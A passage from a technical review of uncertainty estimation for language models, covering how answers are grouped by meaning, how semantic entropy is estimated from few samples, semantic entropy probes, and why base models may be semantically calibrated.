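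Kuhn and colleagues inspected their classes and found no noticeable problem with sample order, but they did not measure its effect. *Functional Entropy* (2026) measured it for computer programs, which it groups by whether they do the same thing. It recomputed three scores ten times, shuffling the ten samples each time, for two models and two programming languages. The correlation between runs was above 0.82 in all 12 combinations of score, model and language, and above 0.94 in ten of them, and the AUROC varied little.

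One of the three scores does not depend on order, so its variation comes only from randomness in the judging model. Order therefore seems to be a minor source of error for code. The effect could be larger for free-text answers that differ by small degrees, as the tower heights do.

### Other grouping rules

A general language model can replace the NLI classifier. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and two answers and asked whether the first answer entails the second. They chose GPT-3.5 because it agreed well with human raters and helped detect wrong answers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), an overview of uncertainty methods, considers language-model judges more flexible than NLI classifiers. A user can change what counts as the same answer by rewriting the prompt, but each comparison takes two calls to a much larger model.

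Nakkiran and colleagues reduce each answer to a standard short form before comparing anything. For full-sentence answers to factual questions, the process has two stages:

1. A language model, Qwen3-14B-Instruct, extracts the core answer. Its instructions are to remove filler, expand abbreviations, write numbers as digits and put full dates in a standard format. It must not add missing information or correct the answer.
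2. The same model judges whether two short answers agree, which handles remaining differences such as "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle".

Extraction labels each answer without reference to the other samples, and having the same label is always an equivalence relation. The order of the samples therefore can't affect the classes after the first stage, which is an advantage over testing pairs. This guarantee doesn't hold in the second stage, which compares pairs again.

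Embeddings can be used to group answers without an entailment test. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model trained to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) embeds each answer together with its question and then groups the embeddings by distance.

One method uses K-medoids, which picks K of the sampled answers as centres and assigns every other answer to the nearest centre to form K classes. The method tries several values of K and rejects any grouping in which the members of a class lie too far from their centre on average. It chooses among the remaining groupings by comparing the spread within classes with the distance between them, and stops adding classes once the improvement becomes small. Because each centre is an actual answer, a person can read it to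 see what the class represents.

However, the procedure considers only groupings with at least two classes, unless all the embeddings are virtually identical. If nine samples are "Paris" and one is "It's Paris", the program will normally put them in two classes, even though they all give the same answer. In the experiments, the model was asked to answer as briefly as possible, which makes this less common but does not rule it out.

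The rules differ in cost and in their main weaknesses. The figures here are for grouping ten answers:

| Grouping rule | Model runs needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | None | Splits paraphrases |
| NLI classifier (Kuhn and colleagues) | 18 to 90 runs of a small model | Misses some paraphrases; order can matter |
| Language-model judge (Farquhar and colleagues) | 18 to 90 calls to a large model | Cost; order can matter |
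| Short-answer extraction (Nakkiran and colleagues) | 10 calls, plus comparisons of the short answers | Can remove a detail that matters |
| Embeddings (Raveendran and colleagues) | 10 runs of a small model | Distance thresholds need tuning |

A program can use the classes for more than counting. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* describes Self-Assessment, a 2026 method by Cao and colleagues that turns the classes into the options of a multiple-choice question and reads the model's probability for each one. This helps because token probabilities apply directly to multiple-choice answers but not to free text. However, any errors in the grouping carry over to the options.

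### How fine the classes should be

Even a perfect entailment test can give an unhelpful grouping. Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The model answered "1 October 1998", and the reference answer was 1998. Some samples gave the full date and others only the year. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the procedure put them in separate classes. The resulting entropy was high enough for the method to flag the answer as a likely error.

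If six of ten samples gave the full date and four gave only the year, the strict rule would assign the full date a confidence of 0.6. A rule that ignored the difference would give the merged answer a confidence of 1. Both numbers describe the samples accurately, because all ten give the year as 1998 and six also give the day as 1 October. Someone compiling a list of launches by year needs the confidence of 1, while a lawyer checking whether a service began before a contractual deadline needs the 0.6.

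The wording of the question can determine whether two answers mean the same. For "In which year did the service launch?", the full date and the year alone are equivalent, because the day and month are irrelevant. For "On what date did the service launch?", the year alone is incomplete. "When did the service launch?" doesn't specify how precise the answer must be, so whoever designs the grouping rule has to decide.

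Published methods make this choice in different ways, often in the wording of a prompt. *VISTA* tells its judge to ignore differences in level of detail. Nakkiran and colleagues treat places and dates differently. Their extraction prompt keeps only the most precise part of a location, so "Seattle, Washington" becomes "Seattle". It leaves a bare year unchanged, so "1998" and "1998-10-01" remain different strings until the second stage compares them. Applied literally, the rule for places would also reduce both "Portland, Oregon" and "Portland, Maine" to "Portland", merging two different cities.

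For claims in biographies, Farquhar and colleagues returned to DeBERTa and loosened the test because DeBERTa missed more matches than the GPT models did. Two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. Under this test, "1998" would match both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", although the two full dates contradict each other. All three could end up in the same class if "1998" came first, whereas the full dates would be separated if one of them came first. Loosening the test can therefore group answers that differ only in detail, but it can also make the classes depend more on the order of the answers.

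The correctness label needs the same level of detail as the classes. Suppose a grader accepts any date in 1998, while the grouping rule separates full dates from years. The grader may then mark nearly all answers with a confidence of 0.6 as correct, which will make the model look underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues avoid much of this mismatch by applying the same grouping rule to the reference answer. Farquhar and colleagues have GPT-4 judge separately whether the model's answer means the same as the reference in the context of the question.

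### How much the rule changes the score

Raveendran and colleagues compared their embedding method with semantic entropy based on entailment, using four open models and five question sets. Across the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change in AUROC ranged from −0.014 to +0.023 and averaged +0.005. The embedding method did better in 16 combinations, but the reported standard deviations were between 0.02 and 0.04, so the individual differences are too small to establish that either method is better. Three of the four losses were on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, possibly because embeddings of different numbers can lie close together.

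The comparison also favours the embedding method because Raveendran and colleagues tuned its two thresholds separately for each model and question set, choosing the values that gave the best AUROC on graded answers. The maximum average distance they allowed within a class was about twice as large for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat as for Falcon-7B-Instruct. Using the method on a new model would therefore require graded answers to set the thresholds, whereas the entailment test needs none. They do not report running times. They also report no human check of the classes, so their results do not show which rule groups answers more accurately.

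The two methods may differ in more than how they group answers. Raveendran and colleagues weight each answer by its full string probability, while Farquhar and colleagues' version of semantic entropy corrects for length. Some of the change in AUROC could come from this difference.

Kuhn and colleagues' temperature experiment suggests that very poor grouping hurts the score. On CoQA, semantic entropy ranked answers better than length-normalised entropy over strings at low temperatures, but worse at high temperatures. They attribute the reversal to nonsensical answers being difficult to group. Temperature changes the samples as well as how accurately they are grouped, so the experiment does not measure the effect of grouping alone.

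Two rules can also have similar AUROC values but assign different confidence. Suppose one rule groups answers correctly, and another splits each of those classes in half. The second rule halves every confidence value but leaves the ranking of the questions unchanged, so the AUROC stays the same. If the first rule gives a confidence of 0.8 to answers that are right 80% of the time, the second gives those answers 0.4.

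## Semantic entropy and its estimation from a few samples

After a grouping rule sorts the samples into meaning classes, a program computes a score from the classes. The best-known score is semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues estimated with a different formula in 2024. It is low when a model nearly always gives the same answer to a question and high when its answers vary widely in meaning. The definition covers every answer the model could give, but a program normally has only five or ten sampled answers, so much of the research concerns estimation from small samples.

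### Definition

In symbols, the semantic probability of a meaning class c is

p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), over all strings s in c

Semantic entropy is the entropy of these class probabilities:

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) ln p(c | x), over all classes c

In Kuhn and colleagues' second example, the answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London" have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Merging the first two, which have the same meaning, lowers the entropy from 0.94 to about 0.33 (0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30).

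The difference (0.62 before rounding) is the uncertainty about wording. It equals 0.9, the probability that the model answers Paris, times 0.69, the entropy of its choice between "Paris" and "It's Paris". For any grouping, the entropy over strings equals the semantic entropy plus the average entropy of the wording within each class.

### Three estimators

The 2023 formula takes the K classes found in the sample and averages the negative logarithms of their probabilities:

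SE(x) ≈ −(1/K) Σ ln p(Cᵢ | x)

Kuhn and colleagues call this an unbiased estimator of semantic entropy, but in their own example, where Paris has probability 0.9 and London 0.1, it gives (0.11 + 2.30)/2, or 1.20, when the true value is 0.33. The formula includes each class once, so London counts as much as Paris. Such an average estimates the entropy only if each class appears in proportion to its probability. With nine terms for Paris and one for London, the average would be 0.33.

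Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues found this error in the published code as well (*Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, 2024). More samples don't fix it. As long as the class probabilities sum to no more than 1, the formula never gives less than ln K, the entropy of an even split between K classes. If London's 0.1 were split into 0.09 for London and 0.01 for Rome, the true entropy would be 0.36, but the formula would give 2.37 once both answers had been sampled. The formula does not estimate the stated entropy, though it can still rank questions because those with more classes tend to get higher values.

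The 2024 formula weights each class by its share of the probability in the sample. With w(Cᵢ) as the sum of the probabilities of the sampled strings in class Cᵢ, it is:

P(Cᵢ) = w(Cᵢ) / Σ w(Cⱼ)

SE(x) ≈ −Σ P(Cᵢ) ln P(Cᵢ)

If the sample contains all three strings from the example, this gives the correct 0.33. Each distinct string has to count once, however often it turns up. Adding the probability of "Paris" five times, "It's Paris" four times and "London" once would weight each string by both its probability and its number of appearances, and give 0.11.

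In their main method, Farquhar and colleagues replace each string's probability with its length-normalised score. These scores can sum to more than 1, so the formula has to rescale them to sum to 1, but this does not recover the model's probabilities. The earlier invented example had three answers: "Paris", a full sentence naming Paris, and a full sentence naming Rome.

| Weights used | "Paris" | Sentence naming Paris | Sentence naming Rome | Share of Paris | Entropy |
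|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String probabilities | 0.50 | 0.302 | 0.017 | 98% | 0.10 |
| Length-normalised scores | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 72% | 0.59 |

The model almost never writes the sentence about Rome, but length normalisation gives that sentence more than a quarter of the total weight.

The discrete version ignores token probabilities and uses each class's share of the samples. If ten samples split 6, 3 and 1, the estimate is

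0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 ≈ 0.90

This works with any interface that returns text. Farquhar and colleagues state that it converges to the normalised formula as the number of samples grows. That is true if the formula uses the probabilities of the distribution that produced the samples, but not necessarily if it uses length-normalised scores.

| Estimator | Weight of each class | Result for Paris 0.9, London 0.1 | Token probabilities needed |
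|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 formula | Equal | 1.20 | Yes |
| 2024 formula | Share of the sampled strings' probability | 0.33 without length normalisation | Yes |
| Discrete version | Share of the samples | 0.33 if nine of ten samples say Paris, 0 if all ten do | No |

In practice, the last two estimators often agree. McCabe and colleagues found almost no difference, on average, between the two estimators' class shares. The token probabilities helped mainly when a very rare answer appeared in the sample, because they reduced its weight.

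The sampling settings also affect what a program estimates. Farquhar and colleagues consider only the 50 most likely tokens at each step and use nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. If Paris, Rome and London were single tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, nucleus sampling would keep only Paris and Rome. London would never appear, and with more samples the estimated entropy would approach 0.69 instead of 0.94. McCabe and colleagues use neither restriction.

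### Why few samples understate the entropy

Suppose again that a model answers Paris with probability 0.9 and London with probability 0.1. All ten samples will be Paris in 35% of runs (0.9¹⁰), and the discrete estimate will then be 0. In some other runs, the estimate will be too high, such as 0.61 when three samples are London. Over many runs, the estimates average 0.27, compared with a true entropy of 0.33.

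The average is too low partly because classes missing from the sample add nothing to the sum. Another reason is that entropy falls more when London's share drops below 0.1 than it rises when the share goes above 0.1 by the same amount, so errors in the two directions don't cancel.

The problem gets worse as the number of possible meanings grows. McCabe and colleagues consider a question where the second most common meaning is half as likely as the first, the third most common is a third as likely as the first, and so on. With only five meanings, the rarest will appear 0.88 times on average in ten samples, so a set of ten will often miss it. For a question with dozens of plausible answers, ten samples can't show how widely the model's answers spread.

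A grouping rule that splits paraphrases raises the estimated entropy instead, so an estimate can look about right because two errors offset each other. McCabe and colleagues take the grouping as given and correct only the sampling error.

### Estimating how many meanings are missing

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they have caught. McCabe and colleagues start from an entropy estimator that Chao and Shen developed for ecology in 2003. For ten samples split 6, 3 and 1, it works as follows:

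1. Count the classes that appear exactly once. Here there is one.
2. Divide by the number of samples and subtract from 1. The result, 0.9, is the Good–Turing estimate of coverage, the share of the model's probability that belongs to classes already seen.
3. Multiply each class's share by the coverage. The shares 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09.
4. Compute −p ln p for each adjusted share, and divide it by the chance that a class of that size would appear at least once in ten samples. These chances are nearly 1.00, 0.96 and 0.61.
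5. Add the results: 0.333 + 0.369 + 0.355 ≈ 1.06.

The uncorrected estimate was 0.90. Most of the increase comes from the smallest class. A class with probability 0.09 has only a 61% chance of appearing in the sample, so finding one suggests that the sample may have missed others of similar probability.

McCabe and colleagues change how the method calculates coverage. They estimate the total number of classes by dividing the number seen by the Good–Turing coverage, which gives 3/0.9, or 3.33. They compare this with a count by Lin and colleagues that allows for partial similarity between answers, and take the larger of the two. If every sample has a different meaning, the Good–Turing coverage is 0 and the division is impossible, so they use Lin and colleagues' count alone. In steps 3 and 4, they replace the coverage with the number of classes seen divided by the estimated total.

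Converting coverage to a number of classes is imprecise. A coverage of 0.9 leaves 10% of the probability for unseen answers, which could share one further meaning or have fifty different ones. The 3.33 is therefore best read as a small upward correction to the count of three.

They tested the correction on four question sets, using five instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. The true entropy is unknown, so they compared estimates from ten samples with their 100-sample reference values. The correction reduced the mean squared error in all 20 combinations of model and question set, by 31% to 64%. Averaged over the combinations, the error fell from 1.04 to 0.51.

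The corrected entropy can be too high if a very rare answer appears early. For three questions put to Gemma 3 12B, it was at least ten times the reference value. In each case, the 100 samples contained only two meanings, and both appeared among the first ten.

McCabe and colleagues also tested how well 11 scores flagged wrong answers, using the same models and three of the question sets. The corrected entropy ranked fourth or fifth, ahead of the other estimators of semantic entropy, which ranked between seventh and eleventh. The estimated number of meanings, used by itself, ranked between first and fourth. These ranks show which scores did better more often, but not by how much.

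### Keeping the probability of unseen answers

When token probabilities are available, a program can estimate the total probability of the strings it has not sampled by subtracting the summed probabilities of the distinct sampled strings from 1. The 2024 formula discards this information when it rescales the weights, but *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) keeps it.

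Their example is the question of whose coronation William Walton wrote the march *Crown Imperial* for. The five samples are "george vi", "george VI", "queen elizabeth ii", "queen elizabeth" and "edward viii". In one scenario, the probabilities of these strings add up to 0.8. In the other, each probability is half as large, so they add up to 0.4. After rescaling, both scenarios have the same class shares and therefore the same semantic entropy, 1.07. But the model gives some other string 20% of the time in the first scenario and 60% of the time in the second.

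Evidential semantic entropy divides the possible answers into five groups: George VI, Elizabeth II, some other Queen Elizabeth, Edward VIII, and anyone else. The vague answer "queen elizabeth" fits two of these groups, so the method splits its probability equally between them. It splits the probability of the unseen strings equally among all five, then computes the entropy of the resulting distribution.

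| Answer | Sampled strings total 0.8 | Sampled strings total 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| George VI | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Elizabeth II | 0.19 | 0.195 |
| Another Queen Elizabeth | 0.09 | 0.145 |
| Edward VIII | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Anyone else | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| **Evidential semantic entropy** | **1.27** | **1.52** |

The method can also distinguish between questions whose semantic entropy is 0. In one example, all of a model's samples named Charles Dickens as the creator of the fictional Sergeant Cuff (the right answer was Wilkie Collins). In another, all the samples correctly gave "albedo" as the term for how well a celestial body reflects light. The new score was 0.33 for the wrong answer and 0.20 for the right one, because the sampled strings covered less of the model's probability for the Sergeant Cuff question.

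However, an unseen string can have a meaning that is already in the sample. In the coronation example, "King George VI" is missing from the sample but means the same as "george vi". The equal split is a convention that allows for this only roughly, so part of the score still reflects wording. This matters more for long answers, because any single long string has a very low probability and nearly all the probability therefore belongs to unseen strings. Length normalisation can't help, because the method needs probabilities that sum to 1 over all strings. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues therefore limit the method to short answers.

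They ran 40 experiments, one for each combination of ten models and four question sets, with five samples per question. The new score had a higher AUROC than each of seven alternatives in significantly more than half of the experiments. The gains over semantic entropy were small. Across three of the models (12 experiments), the change in AUROC ranged from −0.003 to +0.028 and averaged +0.016.

### How well semantic entropy ranks answers

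The first experiments used OPT, a family of base models from 2022. Kuhn and colleagues gave the 30-billion-parameter version about 8,000 questions from each of TriviaQA and CoQA and sampled ten answers to each question. The model had to answer the TriviaQA questions from memory, whereas the CoQA questions came with a passage.

| Question set | Accuracy | AUROC of semantic entropy | AUROC of the number of classes |
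|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| CoQA | 82.3% | 0.77 | 0.66 |

These results come from the flawed 2023 formula, so they show that its output ranks answers well but don't show that entropy does. On TriviaQA, counting the classes did almost as well. Aichberger and colleagues later compared the flawed formula with a corrected one on four OPT models, using ordinary sampling for both. Correcting the formula raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.82 on TriviaQA and from 0.74 to 0.76 on CoQA. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it rose from 0.45, slightly worse than chance, to 0.85.

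Farquhar and colleagues ran a broader test in 2024. They used six instruction-tuned models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and five question sets covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, web searches and arithmetic. For each of the 30 combinations of model and question set, they tested 400 questions and asked for a single full sentence as the answer. They withheld the background passages that came with some of the questions, because the models made too few errors when given the passages.

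| Score | Average AUROC over 30 combinations |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy over strings, with length normalisation | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy was also stable, with an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, and the discrete version performed about as well. P(True) improved with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest it might become more competitive in very capable models. All these scores were tested on every kind of error, including false answers that a model repeats consistently, which semantic entropy cannot detect.

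Semantic entropy's large advantage over string entropy does not appear in every study. Full sentences can be worded in many ways, so grouping them by meaning removes a lot of irrelevant variation. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues instead asked for answers "as briefly as possible". In the same 12 experiments, semantic entropy beat string entropy in ten, but by less than 0.02 in seven of those.

Grouping answers by meaning does not guarantee a better ranking. In the comparison by McCabe and colleagues, string entropy ranked third or fourth, above the standard versions of semantic entropy, even though the answers were full sentences. The two studies used different models and different formulas for string entropy, and it isn't clear which difference explains the reversal. G-NLL, the score based on a single greedy answer, also beat semantic entropy in most of its settings.

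There is little evidence on recent models. The newest model McCabe and colleagues tested is Gemma 3 12B, from 2025. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues published in 2026 but used LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral 7B, all from 2023. The nearest evidence from a newer reasoning model comes from Matta and colleagues, whose test supports comparing samples but does not test semantic entropy itself.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the error of the uncorrected entropy estimates was 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B, a newer model, compared with 0.46 to 0.68 for the other four models. This may be because Gemma's answers varied less, so a small sample left out fewer of their possible meanings. If other new models also repeat their answers more, semantic entropy will be 0 for more questions and can't be used to rank them.

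### Temperature and the number of samples

Sampling temperature changes both the share of each answer and the entropy. For three cities with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 at temperature 1, the entropy is 0.94. It falls to 0.77 at temperature 0.5 and rises to 1.05 at temperature 2. An operator who sets a threshold at one temperature can't reuse it at another.

For ranking, Kuhn and colleagues found that an intermediate temperature of 0.5 gave the best AUROC on TriviaQA. Raising the temperature makes the samples more diverse, so they cover more of the alternatives, but it also makes the answers less accurate. The same temperature was best for length-normalised string entropy. Because temperature affects rival scores too, a comparison can put one at a disadvantage by using a temperature that doesn't suit it. Farquhar and colleagues used temperature 1 and reported that their method was not particularly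 sensitive to sampling details.

More samples help semantic entropy more than string entropy. In the OPT experiments, semantic entropy's lead over length-normalised entropy widened as the number of samples grew, because it does not count different wordings of the same meaning as extra uncertainty. Kuhn and colleagues concluded that fewer than 20 samples were often enough. McCabe and colleagues found that the first ten samples usually provided the most information about the semantic classes, and that each further ten added little well before the hundredth sample.

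The discrete version is also limited by very small samples because it can then take only a few values. Five samples can split into classes in seven ways, from all five together to all five apart, so many questions will have the same score. Ten samples can split in 42 ways. Token probabilities can break these ties, but they have only a modest effect on ranking. In the same 12 experiments by Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues, the AUROC of the discrete version was between 0.017 lower and 0.010 higher than that of the version with token probabilities.

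### Predicting the entropy from one answer

Generating ten extra answers to every question is expensive. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoid most of this cost by predicting the entropy from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that it computes internally as it processes each token. The prediction comes from a probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. They train it as follows:

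1. For each training question, generate one greedy answer and save a hidden state.
2. Draw ten more answers at temperature 1 and compute the discrete semantic entropy.
3. Label the question "high" or "low", using the threshold that makes the entropies within each group as similar as possible.
4. Train the probe to predict the label from the hidden state.

After training, the probe needs only one answer. It can also work before the model has written anything, using the hidden state at the last token of the question, though the results are slightly worse. Training requires no reference answers, because the labels come from the model's own samples. But the user must have access to the hidden states, which rules out models available only through a text interface.

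The probes distinguished high from low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model, question set and layer. Some of the highest values should be interpreted cautiously, because a probe can do well on BioASQ, the biomedical set, by recognising the type of question. BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions, which usually have low entropy because they have few possible answers.

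Kossen and colleagues checked whether the probes respond to uncertainty by giving LLaMA 2 7B passages containing the answers to TriviaQA questions. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy also fell, although the probe was trained without passages.

Kossen and colleagues then compared these probes with probes trained directly to predict whether answers were correct. On the kinds of question used in training, both detected wrong answers about equally well. On new question sets, the entropy probes did better, with average AUROC gains between 0.022 and 0.105 across six combinations of model and answer length. The researchers suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model, whereas correctness depends on outside facts and may be harder to read from hidden states. The entropy probes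 still performed worse than semantic entropy computed from ten samples.

### Sampling different meanings on purpose

Ordinary sampling often produces the same answer again and again. Aichberger and colleagues instead steer the model towards answers with different meanings. Given the sentence "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", replacing "proposed" with "introduced" leaves the meaning unchanged, but replacing "Einstein" with "Schweitzer" does not. Their method looks for replacements of the second kind that the model also considers likely:

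1. Generate a first answer.
2. Use an NLI classifier to estimate which tokens matter most to the meaning and which replacements would change it most.
3. Combine these two scores with the probability that the language model gives to each replacement, and choose the replacement with the best average.
4. Keep the text before the replaced token, insert the new token, and let the model write the rest.
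5. Return to the first answer and repeat with the next-best replacement.

Treating these answers as ordinary samples from the model would overstate the entropy, so the method multiplies each answer's weight by the probability of the token that was forced. If the model would have written "Schweitzer" only 1% of the time, that answer gets a weight of 0.01. This correction assumes that the replaced token was the one most likely to change the meaning, which Aichberger and colleagues call a strong assumption that needs further study.

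On CoQA, ten answers generated this way contained 74% more meaning classes than ten ordinary samples. The method also used at least 15% to 33% less computation, depending on the question set, because the model did not regenerate the start of each answer. The table gives the average AUROC over four OPT models, using the corrected entropy formula in each case. Diverse beam search is an older method that rewards differences in wording.

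| Sampling method | TruthfulQA | CoQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Diverse beam search | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Replacing tokens to change the meaning | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

TruthfulQA was the only question set on which the new method clearly improved the ranking. On CoQA, it found 74% more meanings but the average AUROC did not change, which suggests that ordinary samples already included the alternatives that mattered for ranking. Ordinary sampling benefited from having its temperature tuned for each question set, which the new method does not need.

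## Calibration when the model is treated as a classifier over meanings

Semantic entropy can rank answers, but a calibration test requires a probability for each meaning. Kuhn and colleagues considered such probabilities intractable for free text. They thought they could estimate entropy, however, by averaging over samples, because it is an expected value.

The probability of a meaning is an expected value. If each output scores 1 when it means Paris and 0 when it doesn't, the semantic probability of Paris is the average score over all possible outputs, weighted by their probabilities. The average over a sample estimates this probability. If 35 of 50 samples mean Paris, the estimate is 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.06 (the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 50). With ten samples, the standard error would be about 0.14. The estimate for any one question is rough, but a calibration test uses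 hundreds or thousands of questions.

### Semantic calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues use such estimates to treat a language model as a classifier. They start with a grouping rule, B, which assigns every possible output to one class, and proceed as follows:

1. Draw several answers to the question at temperature 1.
2. Apply B to each answer.
3. Take the largest class as the prediction and its share of the answers as the confidence.
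4. Apply B to the reference answer, and count the prediction as correct if both are in the same class.

The share estimates the true probability of the top class. A model is B-confidence-calibrated on a set of questions if, for every confidence value c,

P(the top class is correct | the top class has probability c) = c

This is ordinary calibration applied to the top class. When B groups answers by meaning, the confidence is called semantic confidence and the property semantic calibration.

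The definition depends on the grouping rule B and the set of questions, so a model can be calibrated under one rule but not another, or on trivia but not on mathematics. It also covers only the top class. If a model generates Paris 70% of the time and Rome 30%, the definition doesn't require second-ranked answers with 30% probability to be right 30% of the time. Full calibration, a stronger property, requires the whole distribution to be accurate, but with many classes there is no practical way to estimate whether it holds.

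The confidence applies to the most common answer, which may differ from the one the model prints. An operator who shows users a single random sample can't report 0.7 as the confidence in that sample, because the answer will be Rome 30% of the time.

### Why next-token training could produce calibration

Developers train a base model to predict the next token, with no explicit objective for meanings. The training loss for a text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that minimising this loss can produce semantic calibration as a side effect.

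Suppose that a model has a semantic confidence of 0.7 on 100 questions, but its top answer is right on only 60. One could lower the probability of the top class to 0.6 by scaling down every string in it by the same factor and scaling up all the other strings. The choice between the top class and everything else contributes this much to the average loss:

- before: −(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.696
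- after: −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) ≈ 0.673

The rest of the loss stays the same because the relative probabilities within each group of strings haven't changed. The miscalibrated model could therefore have had a lower loss.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly B-confidence-calibrated if and only if changing the probability of its top class by an amount that depends only on that probability cannot reduce its loss. The theorem applies to any model, grouping rule and set of questions, and a second version covers models that are only approximately calibrated.

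The next step is to assume that training a base model leaves no easily learned improvement unused. This is weaker than assuming that the model is as good as it could be, because harder-to-learn improvements may remain. A 2024 theorem by Błasiok and colleagues partly supports this assumption. Roughly, it shows that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then training slightly larger networks to minimise the loss leaves little to gain from those adjustments.

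We still need to explain when the adjustment is easy to learn. A language model can't change the probability of a whole answer directly, because it generates one token at a time. For example, a hypothetical model names Paris 70% of the time, and we want to reduce this to 60%.

| First word | Probability before | Chance that the answer will be Paris | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.35 | 1 | 0.30 |
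| Rome | 0.15 | 0 | 0.20 |
| The | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.50 |

After "The", the chance of going on to name Paris must also fall, from 0.7 to 0.6, which makes the total 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.60. To make the right changes, the model has to predict its own answer, because it needs the values in the third column before it has named any city.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if these values are available at each point in the answer, a small circuit can compute the adjusted token probabilities. This shows that a model could represent the adjustment easily, but not that training would find it. The support for the argument therefore varies from step to step:

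| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Calibration is equivalent to having no improving adjustment | Proved |
| Training a base model removes all easily learned improvements | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker claim |
| The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict its own answers | Proved for representing the adjustment, not for learning it |
| Base models that can predict their own answers are semantically calibrated | Conjectured and tested in experiments |

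The assumption about training also has to hold for each kind of question used to measure calibration. A model trained on a huge mixture of text could have a low overall loss and still be miscalibrated on trivia. Nakkiran and colleagues consider such miscalibration unlikely when the questions resemble a reasonably large part of the training text and the model can easily recognise their type. They would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

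The same reasoning may explain why image classifiers, such as those Guo and colleagues studied in 2017, are sometimes badly overconfident. Their developers care about accuracy and often continue training after the loss on new images has started to rise, whereas developers of language models watch the loss itself and stop before it rises.

The argument leads to three predictions:

- Base models should be semantically calibrated when they answer directly.
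- Further training with a different objective, such as reinforcement learning, may break the calibration.
- Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer, may also break it, because the model often can't predict its final answer before working through the problem.

The last two are weaker than the first. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration in those cases, but doesn't rule it out.

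### What the experiments found

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The maths problems came from GSM8K (grade-school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and the factual questions came from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They used up to 10,000 questions from each dataset and drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, with five worked examples in the prompt.

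The worked examples given to the model used one of three styles: a single word or phrase, a full sentence, or, for maths only, a chain of thought. The calibration measure was a version of the expected calibration error that replaces fixed bins with a smooth average over nearby confidence values.

| Model | Short answer or sentence | Chain of thought (maths only) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Well calibrated in nearly all tests | Underconfident |
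| Instruction-tuned | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Among base models that answered directly, calibration error was not clearly related to accuracy, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that calibration improved with model size. The theory does not explicitly depend on size, since a weak model can be calibrated if it has low confidence in answers that are often wrong.

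The results for short maths answers also make it unlikely that errors in the grouping rule explain the apparent calibration. The base models were well calibrated on these answers too, and a program can extract and compare them without a language model.

Comparisons between base and instruction-tuned models can mix the effects of several kinds of training. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and the fine-tuned version after further training with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Fine-tuning on example answers keeps the loss used in the original training, but DPO replaces it.

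The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This matches the theory and suggests that the training objective matters more than whether the model has learned to follow instructions. But the comparison covers only one sequence of models, so it can't show that every preference-based method has the same effect.

Base models were well calibrated on maths problems when they had to answer immediately, but underconfident when they reasoned first. The problems were the same in both cases, so mathematics itself can't be the cause of the underconfidence.

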